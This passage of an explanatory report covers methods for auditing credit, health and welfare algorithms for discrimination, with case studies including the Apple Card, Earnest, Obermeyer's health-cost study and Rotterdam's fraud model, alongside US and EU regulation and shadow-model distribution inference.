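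The combined test is better at avoiding false accusations than at catching double standards. It rightly finds nothing at Lender 1, but it misses the double standard at Lender 2, where the repayment rates are equal. Thin credit files could make such misses more common, because they pull the risk estimates for a group towards its average. Applicants from that group who clear the cutoff will do so narrowly and repay at close to the minimum rate, so a somewhat harsher cutoff for the group could go unnoticed.

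### Comparing profits instead

Coots and colleagues could deal with averages better because the online platform they studied charged each borrower a rate based on risk. If the platform prices risk accurately, a risky borrower's higher interest makes up for the higher chance of default, so loans to every group should earn about the same. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much.

They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate r that satisfies

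L = c₁/(1 + r) + c₂/(1 + r)² + … + cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

where L is the amount lent and each c is what borrowers paid back in that year (the study used monthly payments and annualised the result). Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%, and loans to Black borrowers 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men.

The researchers considered other explanations for the gaps. Like many lenders, this one wanted extra profit for taking extra risk, but Black borrowers and men were among the groups from which it sought the highest returns. The researchers also considered whether men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers, but a simulation in which every approved applicant took the first offer produced similar gaps. The most useful check for other auditors compared default rates among borrowers with the same interest rate,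 which required no access to the platform's risk score. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

Adding race and gender to the researchers' substitute model corrected its risk estimates. Approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women. The model's score for ranking borrowers by risk rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. US law forbids lenders from using the corrected model because it takes race and gender into account.

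### The applicants who got no loan

Every repayment test leaves out the applicants who were refused. Coots and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that refuses some minority applicants at random and treats the rest fairly. If 1,000 applicants each have a 0.90 chance of repaying and the lender refuses 500 by tossing a coin, about 90% of the other 500 will still repay, and their loans will earn a normal profit. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only about prices, not approvals.

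The gap also affects more elaborate methods. A risk-adjusted comparison needs an estimate of how refused applicants would have repaid, and the model that produces it is trained only on people who got loans. If loan officers approved only the few weak-looking applicants who impressed them in conversation, the model will overestimate repayment among weak-looking applicants in general. Gaebler and Goel had the same difficulty when they checked their assumption on lending data.

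A lender could find out whether applicants below its cutoff would repay by approving a small random sample of them and waiting. That gives the best evidence, but the lender will lose money on some of the loans. Credit bureaus can show how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but only for those who found another lender, and they may have been charged a higher rate that made default more likely.

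### Guessing race from name and address

Auditors of credit cards, student loans and personal loans usually don't know who belongs to which group, because US law bars lenders from collecting that information outside mortgages. They guess instead. The platform in the Coots study estimated gender from first names and race by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two census statistics:

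P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood whose share of the country's Black population is five times its share of the White population. The weights are 0.4 × 5 = 2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 2 / 2.6, or 77%. An auditor can add 0.77 to the count of Black applicants and 0.23 to the count of White applicants, or record only the more likely race. Coots and colleagues tried both methods and got similar results.

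Wrong guesses about group membership mix the groups together, which tends to hide disparities. The student lender described earlier approves 60% of one group and 42% of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.70. If the auditor assigns 20% of each equally large group to the wrong one at random, the measured rates become 56.4% and 45.6%. The ratio rises to 0.81, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail.

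Real errors are not random, however. The method, which federal regulators have also used, will probably label a Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly White suburb as White. If such applicants tend to be richer than other Black applicants, the group labeled Black will look poorer than Black applicants really are, and the measured gap may be too wide. But Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that guessing race can make disparities look substantially smaller, so the real gaps may be larger than the ones they found. An auditor could learn more about the error by asking a sample of applicants for their race and comparing the answers with the guesses.

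### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Creditworthiness is the only defence courts have accepted for a disparity in lending. Even a lender with that defence may lose a disparate-impact case if another practice would meet the same need with less disparity. When the practice is a model, this leads to a search for a less discriminatory model.

The developer searches for an alternative mostly by training hundreds of versions on the same records, dropping a feature, changing a setting, or adding a penalty for unequal approvals to the quantity that training minimises. The developer then measures each version's accuracy and impact ratio. Suppose the student lender's current model has a ratio of 0.70, and 5.0% of its approved borrowers default. A version without the college default rate has a ratio of 0.78 and a default rate of 5.1%. Most people would want the lender to switch, but the lender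 could fairly ask how much extra loss it must accept before the alternative no longer meets the same need.

The model chosen by such a search will also look better than it is, because among hundreds of versions, some will have a good ratio on the test data by luck. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model again on records not used in the search. A failed search is weak evidence that no better model exists, since the developer may not have trained it.

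Choosing a model for its racial results is controversial because the developer uses race to pick the formula, even though the formula doesn't use an applicant's race and is the same for everyone. The Justice Department raised a similar concern about employers who avoid liability by monitoring the racial makeup of their decisions. The goal of the search can also conflict with Becker's standard. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, more accurate risk estimates would have reduced Black approvals, so a search for a higher approval ratio there would tend to favour models that underestimate Black borrowers' risk.

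Better data might help when changing the formula can't, but useful data are hard to find. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, let some applicants with little credit history add records of their Apple device purchases. It ended the programme after concluding that the information did not make its decisions more accurate.

If an auditor's search finds two models that were trained on the same records but have very different gaps, the records did not make the larger gap inevitable.

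### New York and the Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) draws on more evidence than outside auditors usually see: several thousand pages of records and written answers; interviews with applicants, Apple and Goldman Sachs; and Goldman's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints.

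The department ran a regression on the data and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and the bank identified lawful factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the companies' customer service and their failure to explain credit limits.

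The investigation is good evidence against the original accusation, that the bank judged similar men and women differently, but much weaker evidence that the card's model was equally accurate for both. Coots and colleagues observe that if a model doesn't use gender, an audit that adjusts for everything the model uses will show no effect of gender, even when the model's risk estimates for women are systematically wrong. They found this kind of error on their platform, where the estimates for women were too high.

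A repayment test could have helped check for this at Goldman Sachs. The accounts were more than a year old when the department reported, but it published no comparison of how men and women had repaid. It also did not publish the regression results or explain how it had identified applicants' sex. The department warned that lenders build and test their models on past lending data, which may carry earlier discrimination forward. It also cautioned that its findings did not show that access to credit was equal.

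### Massachusetts and Earnest

In its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had not tested the effect of particular inputs or checked its underwriters' decisions. The office objected to the lack of testing itself, separately from the harm it said the college default rate had caused.

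The allegation about training on human decisions is more complicated than the office's press release suggested. The settlement describes the first refinancing model as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose because they thought these would predict default. The office called those choices arbitrary and said that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking them. The allegation about replicating earlier decisions concerned a second model, for new student loans. Only this second complaint resembles a model learning from biased labels, so an auditor who looked only for bad labels in the loan files could have missed the alleged problem with how people selected the first model's features.

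Rejected applicants would have had trouble discovering any of this. Federal law entitles them to specific reasons for the rejection, but the office alleged that staff chose those reasons from a drop-down menu that at times lacked some of the educational variables the models used. An applicant whose college had lowered her score might have been given a different reason.

Earnest denied the allegations, no court ruled on them, and the settlement doesn't report approval rates by race. The settlement does require Earnest to test its models every year and whenever it updates one, stop using college default rates and school rankings, and keep an inventory of the data used to train and test each model. For every application, Earnest must also record the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and, if the applicant took the loan, whether they fell behind on payments. An auditor could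 run most of the tests above on these records, but they would still lack outcomes for refused applicants.

### The 2026 federal rule

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed a federal legal basis for such tests. The CFPB's Regulation B explains how lenders can comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. According to the regulation's web page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau deleted the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July.

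The main argument is over whether the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics covers only intentional discrimination, as the bureau now reads it. The deleted passage had cited the Act's legislative history, which treated the *Griggs* decision on employment as the model for credit. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the rule argue in their complaint, NFHA (2026), that the bureau has contradicted fifty years of consistent treatment by Congress, regulators and courts.

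Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, welcomes the rule on practical grounds, because lenders had faced scrutiny without intending to discriminate and could not easily predict what regulators would object to. Opponents reply that intent is a poor test for software. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), says that discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in AI-based lending. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change.

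The predictability argument has some merit, because an honest lender can easily fail one fairness test while passing another. But the opponents are more convincing on detection. A developer who includes a college's default rate may never have thought about race, and a rule that requires intent gives the lender little reason to find out what effect the variable has. A lender that deliberately uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for race is still breaking the law, because that is intentional discrimination. Statistics can help prove intent, but a disparity alone is no longer enough to bring a claim under the regulation.

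The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that the claims would survive through court precedent. The Act generally does not cover the Apple Card, Earnest's student loans or the personal loans in the Coots study. These are also the kinds of credit for which auditors have to guess at race.

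State law fills part of the gap. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. States can do this under their own statutes, as the Earnest settlement shows. Massachusetts alleged that using college default rates broke the federal credit law and was also an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection statute. The state claim doesn't depend on how the bureau reads the federal law.

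Two lawsuits challenge the federal rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. One of them, SolasAI, sells software for finding less discriminatory models. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in Boston on 29 October. Their lawyers include the National Consumer Law Center. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the Washington case will reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority "may well rule" that the Act contains no such liability. The rule applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside.

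## The case for inspecting the training data

For a repayment test, the student lender would have to use its model on real applicants for a year or more, until some loans had gone bad and an auditor could compare how each group repaid. The auditor can start inspecting the training data before the lender uses the model to refuse anyone.

Inspection also helps the lender decide what to fix. An impact ratio of 0.70 can result from many faults, and, as with the smile detector and the hiring model, adding records will fix only some of them. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), from the US Department of Justice and several other agencies, lists data first among the possible sources of discrimination in automated systems.

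### Counting who is in the records

The inspector counts each group's records and compares the group's share of the data with its share of a reference population. The choice of reference can decide the result. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 20,000 past loans, or 5%, went to members of group B. That looks right if group B makes up 5% of the country's adults. But if 12% of the lender's applicants belong to group B, a representative file would contain 2,400 loans to its members. Applicants are the better reference here because they are the people the model will assess. The inspector should state which reference they used, since a lender can often find some population that matches its files.

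Even a representative file may contain too few people from a smaller group. Say 6% of borrowers in each group defaulted. With 1,000 records from group B, the lender can be fairly confident that the group's true default rate is between 4.5% and 7.5%. With 19,000 records from everyone else, the range is 5.7% to 6.3%. The group B records include only 60 defaults from which the model can learn which members of the group are likely to default. The inspector should therefore count the records for each combination of group and label.

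### Checking the labels

To check a label, the inspector needs a measure from a different source. For example, the inspector could draw 200 loan accounts marked "defaulted" from each group and compare them with the borrowers' bank records. If 10 of the labels are wrong in one group and 30 in the other, the lender's files make the second group look riskier than it is. Ratings are harder to check. An employer could ask new assessors to rate past candidates without seeing their names, but this won't expose a prejudice that the new assessors share with the original ones.

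A label can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has inspectors of medical models check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. An inspector can test this by checking whether people with the same label value differ by group in what the label is supposed to represent.

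### Features that reveal the group

To look for proxies, the inspector trains a second model to predict group membership from the same features. A score of 0.5 means the model ranks people no better than guessing, so the features carry little information about the group, while a score of 0.80 means they carry a lot. The inspector then removes features and retrains the model. If the score falls only from 0.80 to 0.79 without the college default rate, deleting that feature would achieve little, because the remaining features carry nearly as much information about the group.

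Almost every useful feature, including income, is related to group membership to some extent. The inspector therefore also has to measure how much each feature improves the prediction of repayment. A feature that reveals the group but barely improves the prediction is a good candidate for removal. The medical checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These aren't relevant to strokes, but they pick out people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

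The test requires each person's group, which US lenders mostly have to guess outside mortgages.

### Blanks, errors and documentation

The inspector should tabulate missing entries by group and find out how the modeller handled them. Suppose income is blank for 4% of one group and 15% of another, and the modeller filled each blank with the average. Income will then predict repayment less well for the second group, because more of its incomes are invented. To look for wrong entries, the inspector can compare a sample from each group with the original documents. Some gaps are hard to fix, as Blattner and Nelson found with thin credit files.

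Documentation matters because you can rarely tell from a spreadsheet how its rows got there. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a "datasheet", like those that come with electronic components. In the datasheet, the dataset's creators explain why they created the dataset, who is in it, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. For the student lender, a datasheet should give the definition of "bad", the years covered, and any applicants left out.

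The company usually writes the documentation for its training data itself, so the inspector should compare it with the records. If a lender describes a file as "all loans made from 2018 to 2022" and the file has no loans from the second half of 2020, somebody removed or lost those records.

### Testing whether the records caused the gap

A fault in the data may do no harm, but an inspector who can retrain the model can test directly whether it did. Suppose the lender trained the model on its loan officers' past decisions, and the inspector suspects that one office, which supplied 2,000 of the 20,000 records, treated group B harshly. The model approves 60% of one group and 42% of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points. The inspector deletes the office's records, retrains the model with the same features, settings and cutoff, and finds that the gap falls to 11 points.

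Deleting any 2,000 records would change the model a little, so the inspector needs a comparison. If the gap stays between 17 and 19 points in each of 50 random deletions of 2,000 records, the suspect office's records are probably responsible for about 7 points. The random batches should contain the same mix of groups and labels as the suspect one. Otherwise the gap may have changed because the file now contains fewer rejections from group B, rather than because of anything particular to that office.

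If the gap doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. If two offices had the same habit, deleting either one's records might hardly affect the gap, because the model could still learn the pattern from the other's. The inspector would have to delete both. Where better labels are available, replacing the existing ones is a cleaner test than deleting the records, because everything else in the file stays the same.

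Retraining a logistic regression takes seconds, but retraining a large language model thousands of times is out of the question. Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a record without retraining. They are an old statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017. For a model fitted to n records, deleting record i changes the weights by approximately

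Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ gᵢ

where θ stands for the model's weights, gᵢ measures how fast the model's error on record i changes as each weight changes, and H measures how sharply the average error curves upward as the weights move away from their fitted values. A deletion matters most when the model fits the record badly and the remaining records leave the weights loosely determined.

The simplest model has one weight, the average repayment rate. Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers repaid, so the weight is 0.80. If error is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, H is 1, and g for a borrower who defaulted is 0.80 − 0, or 0.80. The formula predicts that deleting that borrower will raise the weight by 0.80 / 100, to 0.808. The exact answer is 80 / 99, or about 0.8081.

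To estimate how deleting a record would affect a disparity, the inspector multiplies the resulting change in the weights by the rate at which the gap between the groups' average scores changes with the weights. After doing this for every record, the inspector can check whether those with the largest estimated effects share an office, a year or a source. The approximation is good for logistic regression, less dependable for large neural networks, and generally worse when the inspector deletes many records together. It is probably most useful for choosing which records to remove in an actual retraining test.

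### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known study of a faulty label concerns software that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex illnesses. Tools of this kind assess roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The software ranked patients by risk, automatically put forward those above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

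Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, they had the software's score, the insurance claims it was based on, and the patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew the label, which was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The software used spending as a stand-in for need and did not use race.

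Counting the software's selections would have shown no bias against Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. Checking its predictions against the label would also have shown no bias against them. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and costs were also close among the patients with the highest scores.

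The researchers found the problem when they compared patients' health instead of their costs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. This happened because the scores predicted cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate Black patients' needs.

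The study's most quoted finding is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The 46.5% is an ideal against which to measure the size of the problem, and no retrained model achieved it.

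Their retraining experiment gives better evidence about the cause. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
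| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, with the same patient data, features and training method. Few audits show so directly what would have happened with different training data. However, the patients selected using the new label accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, which would matter to a hospital that ran the programme mainly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and don't reduce costs overall.

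Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data covering 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the same patients, features and training process, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

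Part of this finding came from outcome testing. An auditor with scores and medical records could have found the gap in health without seeing any training data, but knowing the label explained the gap and suggested how to fix it. The researchers also ran their experiments on the hospital's records, without the manufacturer's national training set. For this kind of fault, one line of documentation naming the label may be more useful to an auditor than millions of training records.

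### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Rotterdam, reporters could examine the training records. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 features to give each person a score between 0 and 1. It calculated the score by adding up the results of 500 decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the person. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived in a home.

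The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED spent nearly two years getting the materials. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, recounts that they sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, but only Rotterdam gave them a model. The city also supplied the source code, a list of features and performance reports, but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of each feature instead, and the reporters found real rows of training data, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts. The city confirmed that it had released the rows by mistake. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that the public waited six years after the model's launch for a full picture of how it worked.

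A head count showed that the model had learned about people under 27 from only 52 of them. They made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative file of this size would have included about 880. Yet the city's own evaluations ranked age as by far the most important feature, and the model gave younger people higher scores.

The documents also showed that about half the people in the training data had a fraud label, whereas the city found some kind of violation in only about 21% of cases when it investigated recipients at random. The file mixed people from random checks with people the city had chosen because of anonymous tips, or because it was investigating a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It also included people the model itself had flagged, so its earlier flags influenced the training of later versions.

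The way a city chooses whom to investigate can create a false pattern in the training data even if every label is correct. Suppose men and women commit fraud equally often, but the city selects most of the women it investigates through tips, which are right 40% of the time, and most of the men through neighbourhood sweeps, which find fraud 15% of the time. A model trained on the results will rate women as much riskier than men. Braun and colleagues give a similar example, though they don't know which groups this affected in Rotterdam.

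A list of the people investigated could have shown which groups the city investigated most, but not the 52 young people, the tips or the sweeps. It also would not have shown that the features included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, or that the city had coded many people's language as "0" and couldn't explain what this meant. The city's code included a test for over-representation by gender, age, district and relationship status, which the city confirmed it had not used, and the list would not have shown this either.

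With the model file, the reporters could also run their own experiments. They made copies of the training data that differed in one respect, such as making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely to be above the high-risk threshold. When the reporters gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be above the threshold. About 20 features measured language in some way, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. An auditor with only black-box access could in principle have run these tests, but would have had to invent realistic people with 315 features each, whereas the reporters could use the real people in the training data.

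Because the accidental release did not include the fraud labels, the reporters could not compare error rates between groups or check whether the young people in the file had committed more fraud. They also could not retrain the model to test whether adding a few hundred young people would have lowered young people's scores. They found serious faults in the data and large disparities in the scores. The faults plausibly contributed to the disparities, but the reporters could not measure by how much.

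Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the feature selection four times before suspending the model in 2021. The suspension followed a warning from government-backed auditors that some of the data could lead to biased results, according to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city later decided that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

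### What the EU will require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes most of these steps legal duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers are the companies and public bodies that develop AI systems or have others develop them. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires them to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

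Other parts of the article address problems like those in the two cases above. A provider must formulate its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which would have required the maker of the health software to consider whether cost is a measure of need. It must identify gaps in the data, such as the young people missing from Rotterdam's data. It must also pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as Rotterdam's did.

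The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The article sets no numerical thresholds. For systems that don't involve training a model, it covers only the testing data, so it would mostly not apply to a scorecard with hand-chosen weights, like Earnest's first.

To examine data for racial bias, a provider usually needs to know people's race, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 10(5) originally provided an exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may process "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if it meets all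 of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations and with records of their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
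- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Under the new article, companies and public bodies that only use a high-risk system may also process such data, as may the providers and users of other AI systems. The article does not oblige them to look for bias. This exception is already in force, so that providers can prepare for the main rules. It gives European lenders an option that most US lenders lack. However, the ban on access by other parties could make an outside auditor's work difficult. Read literally, the article lets a provider test its data by ethnicity but prevents an independent auditor from repeating the test on the same records.

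Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that bought a model like Rotterdam's today could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 10 applied.

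The standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Two of them concern data. prEN 18283 covers bias management. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a draft dated November 2026 that deals with bias from design choices as well as from data. prEN 18284 covers dataset quality. According to its project page, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, it will include metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which could clarify some of what Article 10 leaves vague. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both standards as under development in July.

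The European standards bodies have shortened their procedure to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the bodies can publish a draft without a final vote if the consultation of national members and stakeholders is positive. They will address any comments from that consultation in the next version. If they treat the bias standard this way, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

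## Whether a system's decisions reveal its training data

An auditor who has no access to the training data may be unable to tell from a system's decisions what was wrong with that data. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. It approves 60 people from group A, all of them creditworthy, and 42 from group B. At least three different explanations would fit these numbers.

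Perhaps 60 of group B's applicants are creditworthy too, but 18 of them earn their income from several part-time jobs, which is rare in group A. The model might misjudge and refuse all 18 because the lender's old files contain few loans to group B and almost none to people like these. Or the files might contain plenty of such loans, but the lender's staff recorded irregular payments as missed and wrongly labelled these borrowers "bad", so the model learned to refuse them. A third possibility is that the data may be accurate and representative, and only 42 of group B's applicants are creditworthy.

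| | Few records from group B | Wrong labels in group B | Accurate, representative data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Approved, group B | 42 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Approved borrowers who repay, both groups | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refused applicants in group B who would have repaid | 18 of 58 | 18 of 58 | 0 of 58 |

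The three histories have the same approval and repayment rates. They differ only in the last row, which shows how many refused applicants would have repaid, and lenders don't normally learn that. If this lender approved all 58 refused applicants as an experiment and 18 of them repaid, the auditor could rule out the third history. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether to ask for more records, which would help only in the first history, or for better labels.

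With black-box access, the auditor could submit invented applications and discover that the model refuses people with several part-time jobs. That finding is useful, but either fault would produce the same refusals. If two training sets lead to exactly the same model, the auditor can't tell which one the lender used, even with unlimited queries and access to the model's weights.

Models trained on different data usually differ slightly, for instance in how confident they are about unusual applicants. Computer security researchers have spent years learning to exploit these differences.

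### Estimating a statistic of the training data

Property inference means estimating a statistic of the training data, such as the share of women, from the trained model. Researchers mostly study it as an attack. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, give the example of someone who queries a loan-scoring model to find out what proportion of the people in its training data were of a certain race. An auditor would treat that proportion as a finding, though the lender might consider it a leak. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses little privacy risk to the people in the data because it reveals a general property of the dataset, not a fact about a particular person.

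Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, identify three ways a model can leak the makeup of its training data. First, the model learns the relationship between features and labels in that data. If income predicts repayment differently for men and women, a model trained mostly on men will learn mostly the men's pattern. Second, the kind of model may not match the data. A model too simple to fit both groups will tend to fit the larger one. Third, every training set is finite, so the model's estimates will be rougher for people who resemble few of its examples.

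To detect traces of the training data in a system's decisions, an auditor normally trains shadow models, which are models trained on known data for comparison with the audited one. The auditor starts with rival guesses about the training data, for instance that women made up 50% of the records or 20%. For each guess, the auditor draws many matching training sets from similar records obtained elsewhere and trains a model on each set. The auditor then sends the same test applications to all the models and checks which guess produced shadow models that more closely resemble the audited one.

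Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, measure resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For one application it is

D = Σ n log(n / m)

where n is the probability that a shadow model gives to an outcome, m is the probability that the audited model gives to it, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose the audited model gives an applicant a 0.70 chance of repaying. A shadow model trained on 50% women gives her 0.72, and one trained on 20% women gives her 0.60. The divergences are about 0.001 and 0.023, so this comparison favours 50%. The auditor averages over many applications and combines the results from many pairs of shadow models.

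On a model that predicted income from census records, this method distinguished training sets with 50% women from those with 20% women about 90% of the time. Earlier black-box methods did little better than guessing. The new method even beat the best white-box method in most of the experiments. Suri and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding the relevant pattern among so many parameters.

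The 90% is less impressive compared with data inspection, because an inspector could do about as well by drawing 15 records at random from the real training data and counting the women.

The auditor also has to guess what kind of model the company uses. Accuracy averaged 82.5% over a range of shares when the audited model and the shadow models were all small neural networks. It fell to about 70% when the shadow models were instead random forests, which combine many decision trees, and to 57% when they were simple linear models. Accuracy fell less, from 82.5% to 77.3% on the census data, when Suri and colleagues used only the audited model's final answers and not its probabilities.

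### An audit for missing groups

In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) adapted shadow models for auditors who have no help from the company. They define the audit as a game in which a challenger secretly flips a coin. The challenger draws a training set from a reference population, say one that is half men and half women, if the coin lands heads, or from an alternative population in which one group is scarcer if it lands tails. The challenger then trains a model and lets the auditor query it, and the auditor wins by guessing how the coin landed. The auditor knows the reference population, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the size of the training set, but not the alternative population.

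The two populations in the audit differ only in the size of each group. Within a group, features and labels follow the same pattern in both populations. The game therefore matches the lender's first history, in which group B had too few records, but not the second, in which group B's labels were wrong.

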